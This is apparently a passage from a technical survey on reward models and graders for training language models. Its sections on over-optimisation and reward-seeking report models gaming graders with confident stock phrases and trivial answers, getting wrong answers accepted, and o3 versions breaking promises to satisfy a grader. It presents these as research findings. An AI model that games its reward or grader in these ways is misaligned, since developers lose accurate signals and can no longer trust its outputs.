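Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that reaches this ceiling up to a constant factor. In that case, the scorer gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons, so optimising harder can't lower the average true reward. The theory therefore explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. Gains reverse only if the scorer is systematically wrong, as in the gardening example.

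To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and fitted Qwen scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each scorer, they found the highest gold score that best-of-$N$ reached with $N$ up to 8,192. For the smallest scorer, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, though $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better for the larger scorers. Results were similar when they reweighted the sampled responses by $e^{r/\beta}$ instead of picking the best one.

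This is good evidence that extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the advice on $K$, because the fits concern the height of the peak, not its location. The constants are also not usable as they stand. With $p=1$, the formula implies that a best-of-8,192 search doesn't benefit from more than about 1,500 comparisons, yet the gains kept growing up to 300,000. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies and used no human labels, and name both as next steps.

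### Accuracy and usefulness

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, but how well this works depends on how they will use the model. The benchmark from Malik and colleagues tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. The scores were less predictive for reinforcement learning. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies, provided they suited the policy. Several top-scoring reward models did not help at all because they came from a different line of models than the policy. Performance also dropped when a reward model's training prompts differed from those in the PPO run.

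Other comparisons agree that accuracy is a poor guide for reinforcement learning:

- Shang and colleagues trained four policies with 13 reward models each. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold score stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even with a measure of accuracy designed to ignore harmless errors.
- In *R-Align* (2026), two judges with comparable benchmark accuracy supervised the training of the same policy. The reward rose under both, but one policy kept improving and the other collapsed.
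- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a scorer with 7 billion parameters raised chat scores mainly by making answers longer, while one with 72 billion kept their length stable. A higher benchmark score did not always lead to a better policy.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy-gradient update depends on the gaps between them. A scorer that gives three answers 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 may rank them perfectly, but the advantages are only 0.01, 0 and −0.01. Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are for outputs that the current policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as this variance to the power $-1/3$, so a 1,000-fold fall in variance raises the lower bound on the time tenfold.

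They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and reward models whose scores they had put on a common scale. A separate gold model supplied the true reward.

| Reward | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the policy's outputs | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Fitted to other models' outputs | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
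| True reward with gaps narrowed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

The perfectly accurate reward with narrowed gaps improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on other models' outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

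These correlations come from a few reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues deliberately flattened, and they note that the negative correlation does not hold in general. Their main runs also used a method that omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division would cancel a uniform narrowing of the reward gaps within a group. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, because the true reward levels off sooner, and may then fall, when a model is trained on a learned reward model instead of the true reward itself.

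Best-of-$n$ is different because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate scorer is always the best choice for it.

Errors of the same size can also have very different effects. Shang and colleagues give an example with a best output worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and the rest worth −1. If the mediocre output is much more common at the start, a policy trained on the true reward first concentrates on it and can stall there for a very long time. If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the policy goes straight to the best one, even though an accuracy benchmark would count the error against the scorer.

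### Four remedies

In the gardening example, a KL penalty with $\beta=0.2$ stops the policy while good answers still outnumber lists, but it doesn't correct the scorer's errors. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty acted like stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the penalty also holds back real improvements.

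Early stopping has the same limitation, and it also requires someone to notice when quality has peaked. The training score can't be used for this because it is still rising, and a second reward model may not show the peak either. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model fitted to the same comparisons and with a separate language model prompted to choose between outputs. The prompted language model detected more cases of decline. Both the penalty and early stopping avoid the decline by giving up further improvement.

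Ensembles combine several reward models in the hope that their errors differ. If only one of five scorers overrates the bulleted lists, averaging lowers the lists' score from 1.5 to 0.3, below that of an ordinary answer. If all five overrate them, averaging changes nothing. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows more generally that with $n$ scorers whose errors average out to zero, the shortfall in true reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but adding scorers does not remove any error they share.

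Different reward models share many errors. Eisenstein and colleagues combined reward models in ensembles of five and used each ensemble to pick the best of several summaries. The chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with five from separate runs. During reinforcement learning, however, even separately pretrained reward models made the same mistakes. The share of an assistant's answers in list format rose to about 50%, against 8% in the comparison data, and summaries doubled in length.

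*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes the same pattern when several language models judged school mathematics. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but late in training it still rose while accuracy fell. An ensemble therefore delays over-optimisation but does not prevent it.

Only the fourth remedy adds new information. Developers can collect fresh comparisons on the current policy's outputs and refit the reward model. At $\beta=0.1$, 59% of the answers in the gardening example are lists, so raters would see them constantly and vote them down. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to $k$ rounds of this, assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and that each round covers an equal part of the distance:

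$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

Under these generous assumptions, the formula still has a peak, but it lies $k$ times further out and is $k$ times as high.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small models, using a gold reward model in place of human feedback. After one round, the gold score was negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. After four rounds, the score stayed positive at that distance, but the gains flattened after the third round. Some over-optimisation remained in every design tested.

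The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original version each time. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one, although larger reward models narrowed the gap to pooling the data.

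New comparisons can correct only the errors that raters notice. The hurried raters in the study by Wen and colleagues often accepted wrong answers, and retraining a reward model on such judgements would reinforce the errors.

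## Language models as graders, with principles and rubrics

A grader is a language model that scores outputs according to written instructions. If it overrates bulleted lists, its developers can add "give no credit for lists that ignore the question" to the instructions and start the next run the same afternoon. To fix the same problem in a reward model, they have to collect new comparisons and retrain it.

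Unlike a reward model, whose standard is stored in parameters that nobody can read, a grader follows a written standard that anyone can read, dispute and edit. But the grader must still interpret that text, for example to decide whether an answer ignores the question, and its interpretation depends on its training. Wolfe lists some of the resulting biases in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. Graders may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, its length or the fact that they wrote it, and they struggle to evaluate answers to problems they can't solve. Better instructions can reduce the first three biases, but the last problem is harder to fix and matters a great deal when nobody knows the correct answer.

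### From a constitution to a rubric

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 as a way to make a model harmless with far fewer human judgements. The "constitution" is a short list of principles in plain English. In the first stage, the model answers a provocative request, criticises its answer using a principle, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model uses a principle to pick the better of two answers. Developers fit a reward model to these choices and train against it, as they would with human choices.

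Other developers adopted the second stage under the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). These methods are meant to predict which answer a human rater would have preferred, so they can inherit the raters' biases, as *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* points out.

By 2025 the written standard had become more detailed. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot first trained its model Kimi K2 to act as a judge, using public and in-house preference data. One copy of the model then scored pairs of answers from another copy against written rubrics. One criterion was that answers should be succinct but still address everything the user wanted.

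Many recent methods use a separate rubric for each prompt and use the grader's marks as the reward, without fitting a reward model. Grading with a language model can also be combined with reward modeling. Facebook Research's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* proposes using reinforcement learning to train the grader to reason about an answer before scoring it.

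### Scoring four essays

Take the request for an essay on whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre. Someone first writes down what a good essay would contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model do this, sorting its criteria into four categories: essential, important, optional and pitfall. The grader then marks every rollout on every criterion. If $c_k$ is 1 when the essay meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, a simple reward is

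$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

With four made-up criteria and four rollouts, the marks might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: takes a position and gives a reason | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Important: considers drivers on low incomes | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pitfall: avoids invented statistics | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
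| Optional: is under 600 words | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Advantage | | +0.23 | +0.06 | +0.06 | −0.35 |

The update then works exactly as it did for the arithmetic problem with a known answer.

Essay 3 contains an invented statistic, but the update still reinforces it slightly because honesty about figures has no more weight in the rubric than attention to poorer drivers. If the grader doesn't notice that the statistic is invented, essay 3 scores a perfect 1, its advantage rises to +0.25, and the update reinforces it more than any other essay. Originality earns no credit because no criterion mentions it.

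Either a model or human experts can write a rubric's criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a model writes them after seeing the question and a reference answer, which its instructions describe as ideal but not necessarily exhaustive. Much of the information in the reward can therefore come from that answer, and an unsolved problem doesn't have one. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), who work at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, use criteria from human experts in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*. Among the choices that affect the quality of the reward, they list splitting criteria, attending to the user's intent and calibrating the grader.

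Rubrics can help even when the final answer is known. A rubric can penalise arithmetic errors that cancel out, which a pass/fail score of the final answer would reinforce. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that uses rubrics this way in mathematics. It also describes work that found that combining rubric rewards with checkable rewards was better than using either alone.

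### Graders that prefer machine prose

Researchers at Meta tested whether a grader can recognise expert writing. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), they removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement. A language model then compared the replacement with the original, in both orders. The graders preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model (Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6) wrote and which judged. Length can't explain much of this preference, because the replacements had to stay within about 15% of the original's word count.

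Using a rubric made the problem worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each section and a grader applied them, the model's version scored higher than the author's every time. The criteria rewarded breadth and fluency and tended to penalize deliberate omissions, so a model trained against such a rubric would learn to include material that an author would choose to leave out.

Meta's remedy is to assume from the start that the expert passages are better, much as SPIN does with its training data. A program revises the instructions for writing rubrics until those rubrics score the expert passages above the machine's. In a preliminary check on held-out papers, the expert's average lead rose from −4.2 to +2.76 over seven rounds of revision. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B against the new rubrics, with a larger Qwen model as the grader, and used GPT-5.6 to score the results on a scale where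 human writing gets 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | best: 6.8 |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | GPT-5.6: 7.9 |

On sections of papers, the trained model reached 9.60 on the least favourable of three rubrics.

Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced that they had solved the problem of "AI slop". The human evidence for this consists of 38 judgements. The researchers compared sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 16 of 18 cases. Readers of stories preferred it in 19 of 20. These results show only that the model improved with training. The near-human scores come from rubrics that Meta had built to favour expert text, and Meta acknowledges that those rubrics may still favour its own model.

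The first finding also assumes that the published section was better than its replacement, which is plausible for most papers but surely not for all. The comparisons do show that these graders have different standards from the experts who wrote the papers, and that training would have followed the graders' standards.

### Asking whether the answer is correct

A grader needs no rubric for each problem if one question fits them all. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts show an evaluator the problem, the full solution and the final answer, and ask "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to "Yes". A probability of 0.9 earns −0.11 and a probability of 0.5 earns −0.69. With several questions $k$ and several evaluators $j$, the reward is a weighted sum:

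$$r(x,y)=\sum_j v_j\sum_k w_k\log p_{j,k}$$

Here $p_{j,k}$ is the probability that evaluator $j$ gives to the desired reply to question $k$, and people choose the weights $v_j$ and $w_k$.

Rentschler and Roberts trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used the model itself as the evaluator. Its accuracy rose from roughly 30% to more than 90%. Accuracy followed almost the same curve in an otherwise identical run that compared each answer with the correct one. The evaluator's parameters changed along with the model's, but using a frozen copy of the original model as the evaluator worked about as well.

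School mathematics is a favourable case for this method. A model whose score rises from 30% to 90% in a short training run probably knew how to solve most of the problems at the start, and so could recognise a sound solution. We can't tell from this result how well the method would work on problems that the evaluator can't follow.

Even here the match with the labelled run did not last. When Rentschler and Roberts kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply, as happens when reward models are over-optimised. The solutions had become formulaic. They repeated the final answer many times or included the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The evaluator tended to answer yes to confident assertions, as people in surveys sometimes do.

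A few true labels prevented most of the drop in accuracy. Rentschler and Roberts put the correct number into the evaluator's prompt for a random share of the problems. With 10% of problems labelled this way, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it fell only slightly.

The logarithm may help explain why so few labelled problems are enough. Suppose a stock phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99, which raises the log probability by about 0.1 per problem. If the phrase comes with a wrong answer, and the evaluator is given the right one, the probability of "Yes" might drop to one in 10,000, which lowers the log probability by about 9. One labelled problem in a hundred is then roughly enough to cancel the gain. But the labelled and unlabelled problems in this experiment came from the same set. For questions that nobody has answered, the labels would have to come from easier questions,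 where the evaluator's mistakes may be different.

### Models that grade themselves

Self-Rewarding Language Models (Meta, 2024) trains a model on its own grades. The model writes several answers to a prompt and scores each out of five, following written instructions. DPO then trains it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, and the new version writes and grades the next round of answers. The process is meant to improve the model's grading as well as its writing.

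Written criteria matter a great deal when a model grades its own answers. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small Qwen model choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer, with no guidance about what to reward. The 60 runs used the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, mostly questions about the model itself, but they produced very different models. Some claimed human-like feelings, one produced hyphenated word salad, and one praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls it a toy project, and most design choices remain untested, but this variation is what one would expect if the reward contained almost no information from outside the model.

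A far more careful attempt comes from De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They wanted to improve a model's moral judgement by rewarding good arguments. From classic novels and other literary works, they extracted 156 dilemmas in which two duties conflict, and used a logic solver to confirm that no action could satisfy both. A small Gemma model then trained in a tournament against itself:

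1. The model writes eight arguments about a dilemma from one ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism.
2. The same model compares all 28 pairs on the quality of the argument, in both orders, which makes 56 judgements.
3. If its preference changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
4. Software fits a strength to each argument, subtracts a penalty for length and reinforces the arguments that come out above the others' average.

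The third step needs a version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties. With $s_i$ for the strength of argument $i$, the chance that it beats argument $j$ is

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\nu e^{s_j}},\qquad \nu>1$$

If $\nu=1.5$ and the two are equally strong, each wins 40% of the time and the remaining 20% are ties.

The judge was reasonably good at its task. On 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, it gave the same verdict in both orders about two thirds of the time, and 78.5% of those verdicts matched the human favourite. Where the human preference was clearest, 93.3% did. But the moral judgement that the arguments were supposed to improve hardly moved in the right direction:

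| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a situation | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model wrote more decisively. Its arguments used more words like "must" and "should", which were the words most closely associated with its reward. These words make a verdict sound firm whether or not it is right. The way the tournament handled order also didn't make the model a steadier judge. It left 47.3% of the human-rated pairs unresolved after training, up from 33.5% before.

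The gain in consistency was also easy to get without training. Four worked examples in the prompt reduced the untrained model's order effect to 2.1%, although the model then accepted the user's framing much more often. These results come from one small model and a few literary sources, so a larger model might do better. Still, the training failed at its actual purpose even though the judge agreed with people about arguments, because making a good argument is different from making a good judgement.

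### Learning to please the grader

In these cases a rollout happened to contain something the grader scored highly, and the update reinforced it. A model could also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and supplying it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, and uses "grader" for any automatic process that scores outputs, including a program that runs tests. A model counts as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

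Training scores can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that simply does what its developers want, because both produce the same outputs as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents to change their beliefs. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed the roles. Putting these claims in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

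Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The models were early and late versions from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 coding tests with harmless differences, such as single or double quotation marks, the later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers. Their responses to conflicts without a grader changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment on the open model gpt-oss-120b, a version that had learned to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points towards the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

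The o3 figures describe unfinished versions, not the released product, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The 87% is close to the rate at which the late version broke promises before it read any documents. Believing that the grader rewards completion therefore changed its behavior little, and most of the gap comes from believing that the grader rewards honesty. That would fit a model that already expected graders to reward finished tasks, though the comparison can't prove it.

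*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project done during a training course, tried to reproduce the effect by applying the method to Olmo 3, but did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. A single attempt on a different model does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that such training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

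Whether the habit spreads depends partly on how common it is at the start. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics. If a behaviour occurs in a share $\pi$ of rollouts and earns $g$ more reward than the alternative, its log-odds grow at a rate proportional to $g\,\pi(1-\pi)$. This growth is about 25 times slower at a share of 1% than at 50%, so a rare habit can earn more reward from the start and still take a long time to become noticeable. A related equation for the reward, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

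The variety of training tasks may also matter. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and tests it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. If a run covers 100 kinds of task equally, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced in 1% of the batches, while guessing what the grader will reward can be reinforced in all of them. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, reached the same hypothesis with a toy model in which enough variety let reward-seeking prevail even when it started out very rare.

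The o3 experiment doesn't test this prediction, because it compared earlier and later points in one run without varying the mix of tasks. If the prediction is right, developers face a trade-off, since adding more varied tasks is also the standard way to stop a model from relying on a trick that works in only one task.

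## Checking an answer that nobody knew

If a model answers that 8,633 is 89 × 97, a computer can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers. Finding these factors by trying the prime numbers in order takes 24 divisions, while checking them takes one multiplication. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap. When the gap is wide, a reward can be accurate even if nobody knew the answer when training began, because it comes from a calculation instead of a grader's opinion, which a confident tone can sway.

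### Stored answers and tests

Developers use the term "verifiable reward" both for comparing an answer with a stored one and for testing whether the answer does what the problem asks. Unlike comparison, testing can work even if nobody has already solved the problem.

Mathematics training mostly relies on known answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model write its final answer in a box, and software compared it with the known answer. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. As in *DAPO*, the reward did not depend on how the model reasoned, but it could not have been used to score a problem with no known answer.

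Some program tests depend on an existing correct solution, and others do not. A competition problem usually comes with test inputs and the outputs that a correct program produced for them. Guo and colleagues needed tests for 7,655 competition problems whose official tests were not public. They had a language model write programs that generate tests, used known-correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept the tests that exposed faulty submissions. These tests can score a program that nobody has written before, but only for a problem that people have already solved. A sorting program can be tested without an earlier solution, by checking that its output is in order and contains the same items as the input.

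### Testing an integral with numbers

Solving an integral means finding a function $F$ whose slope equals a given function $f$ everywhere. This can take an ingenious substitution. But over any short interval, $F$ must change by exactly the area under $f$, and a computer can approximate that area without knowing $F$. Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, turned this fact into a reward:

1. The model proposes a function $F$.
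2. The software picks five random points between −10 and 10 and places an interval of length 0.1 around each.
3. It computes the area under $f$ and the change in $F$ over each interval.
4. If the two numbers agree to within 1% on all five intervals, the answer counts as correct.

One of their examples is $f(x)=(x^2+1)/(x^4+2x^2+1)$. Suppose one rollout proposes $\arctan x$ and another proposes $\tfrac12\ln(x^2+1)$. At three sample points, the check would give:

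| Centre of interval | Area under $f$ | Change in $\arctan x$ | Change in $\tfrac12\ln(x^2+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | −0.0400 |
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| 3 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 |

The logarithm is wrong, but it passes at $x=1$ because its slope happens to equal $f$ there. The other points expose it.

Training against this check raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on 100 university-level integrals from 1% to 82%. The starting accuracy was so low partly because Simonds and Yoshiyama chose problems that this model could not solve. When they trained on only their ten original problems, accuracy never exceeded 3%, presumably because almost every rollout received zero reward. The successful run used about 5,000 model-written variants of those ten problems, most of them meant to be easier. Nobody had to solve the variants before they were used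 for training.

The difficulty of the variants was hard to control. The integral above simplifies to that of $1/(x^2+1)$, which appears in the same example as an easier variant two levels down. The variant between them, $x^2/(x^4+1)$, is harder than either. About 8% of the variants were effectively unsolvable. These wasted computation but did little other harm, since attempts at them received no reward.

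In early versions of the check, models could also earn the reward with trivial answers, such as the integration symbol itself, until Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters. An unevaluated integral has the right numerical value at every point, so a model could pass the test by returning it without solving the problem.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof assistant such as Lean leaves far less room for this, because it checks every logical step instead of a few sample points. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, used Lean to train AlphaProof, a DeepMind system modelled on AlphaZero. AlphaProof builds a proof out of tactics, which are commands that change what remains to be proved. It loses one point for every tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits the goal into parts, only the longest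 part counts, so the deduction for parts that need four and seven tactics is seven points, not eleven. This encourages the system to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

A system that proves theorems needs many different statements to practise on, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements. Some translations changed the meaning of the original problem, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. It chose between the two at random, so false statements were useful as well as true ones.

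AlphaProof needed no stored proofs of these statements, but before reinforcement learning it trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and on 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. The main training then took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's chips running for 20 days.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of the five problems given to AlphaProof required an answer as well as a proof, such as a list of all functions with some property. Another model, Gemini, generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and took two to three days on each. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, one below the threshold for a gold medal.

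People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. A faulty translation does little harm in training, but it matters a great deal when somebody wants the answer to a particular question, because Lean checks only the proof of the translated statement. For example, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard problem into an easy one.

Lean's proof check also works as a reward for an ordinary language model that writes whole proofs. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) uses this reward with GRPO and trains only on statements for which 2 to 16 of 32 earlier attempts passed. This selection serves the same purpose as the filter in *DAPO*.

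This kind of checking now extends to open problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that the systems Aristotle and AxiomProver have each formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which shows that a computer can check an answer that nobody knew in advance. These results are not evidence of how developers trained the models. A model trained mostly on problems with stored answers could still produce a new proof for Lean to check.

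### Ranking solutions when the best one is unknown

For some problems, even a perfect answer would be hard to recognise. A computer can quickly check that a delivery route visits every customer and add up its length, but proving that no shorter route exists may be infeasible. Lin, Gao and colleagues therefore reward an attempt for being better than the model's other attempts (*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, 2026).

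Their method, RiVER, trains on 12 tasks from AtCoder's heuristic contests, in which programmers compete for the highest score on problems of this sort. The model writes 16 programs for a task. Software runs all of them on the same ten hidden test cases and ranks them separately on each case:

- A program that crashes, runs out of time or breaks a rule gets −1.
- The best program gets 1.
- The others get between 0.5 and −0.5, depending on their rank.

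A program's average over the ten cases serves directly as its advantage.

Ranking prevents test cases with large scores from dominating. Suppose program A scores 5,000, 10 and 10 on three cases, and program B scores 4,900, 40 and 40. A has the higher average, although B is only 2% worse on one case and four times better on the other two. The extra reward for the winner helps prevent many mediocre programs from outweighing the best one. Without it, ten near-copies of a mediocre program with an advantage of 0.2 each would together affect the update more than one excellent program with an advantage of 1. Two programs that tie for first get 0.5 each, so copies of the winner don't all receive the full reward.

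The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The rating comes from heuristic contests. The other columns give the percentage the model solved of ordinary programming problems, which have exact tests.

| Reward | Contest rating | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | USACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 845 | 56.1 | 49.2 | 40.4 |
| Raw scores | 903 | 56.7 | 49.3 | 40.2 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 960 | 56.7 | 49.1 | 39.7 |
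| RiVER | 987 | 58.3 | 51.4 | 43.3 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that raw scores improve contest results but fail to transfer to ordinary problems. The results for their second model, GLM-Z1-9B, support this less well, since raw scores raised it from 49.2% to 53.3% on LiveCodeBench v5, most of the way to RiVER's 54.7%. The gains on ordinary problems are modest, but they came from only 12 tasks, and nobody supplied a best solution to any of them.

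Scores also provide a signal where pass/fail tests do not, because software can still rank 16 working programs when all of them are poor.

### When the checker is a model

Mathematicians write most proofs in prose, which Lean can't check. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), experts scored model-written proofs as 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors, and 0 if fatally flawed. Shao and colleagues then trained a language model to verify proofs. It wrote an analysis of each proof and predicted the experts' score, and it received less reward the further its prediction was from the actual score.

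This reward let the verifier get credit for correctly giving a flawed proof 0 even if it described an error that wasn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's analyses, trained a "meta-verifier" on those scores, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The average mark for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in predicting proof scores. The meta-verifier gave those marks itself, so the improvement is less certain than it looks.

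The verifier then provided the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own work, and the assessment made up 24% of the reward. A worthless proof with an accurate account of its flaws could earn 0.24, while the same proof presented as perfect earned nothing. This incentive matters because the model tended before this training to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

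As the proofs improved, people took longer to find the remaining errors, so Shao and colleagues automated the scoring. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every error the verifier reported. A proof with no confirmed errors received full marks. In the last two rounds of training, these scores replaced human ones entirely.

Repeating the analysis helps if each attempt has some chance of catching the error. If 64 independent analyses each have a 10% chance, all of them miss the error about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier never recognises an error, all 64 miss it and the proof enters the training data as correct. In quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but these checks can reveal such errors only if the experts notice them.

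The final results are better evidence, because experts marked them. Using a large amount of computation per problem, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90.

When a check is simple, a model may be able to judge its own answers without expert scores. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example using 2, 3, 5 and 7 to make 19. Finding (7 × 3) − 2 takes some search, but checking it is easy. He and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on 4,000 such puzzles, using each model's own verdict on its answers as the reward. This worked much better than rewarding the model's confidence in its output.

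The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy exploiting them. Accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. They interpret this as resistance to reward hacking, although 50% is low for a task that a short program can check perfectly. A version of the smaller model that had already been trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%, and it worked with both checking prompts, while the version without that training worked with only one.

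Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, found that the wording of the prompt mattered even more. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown with a frozen copy as the judge, and tried four prompts. With three of them, the model learned to get wrong answers accepted. With the most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20%, as much as when a program checked the answers.

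The two integration studies also allow a rough comparison of numerical checking with judging by a model. Both trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 9,000 variants of questions from earlier qualifying exams for MIT's Integration Bee. The model scored 50% on the qualifying exam before training, 73% after training with the numerical check, and 67% after training with GPT-4o as the judge. Simonds and colleagues stopped the GPT-4o run because of its cost while the model was still improving, so the real difference may be smaller.

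### Small errors in the checker

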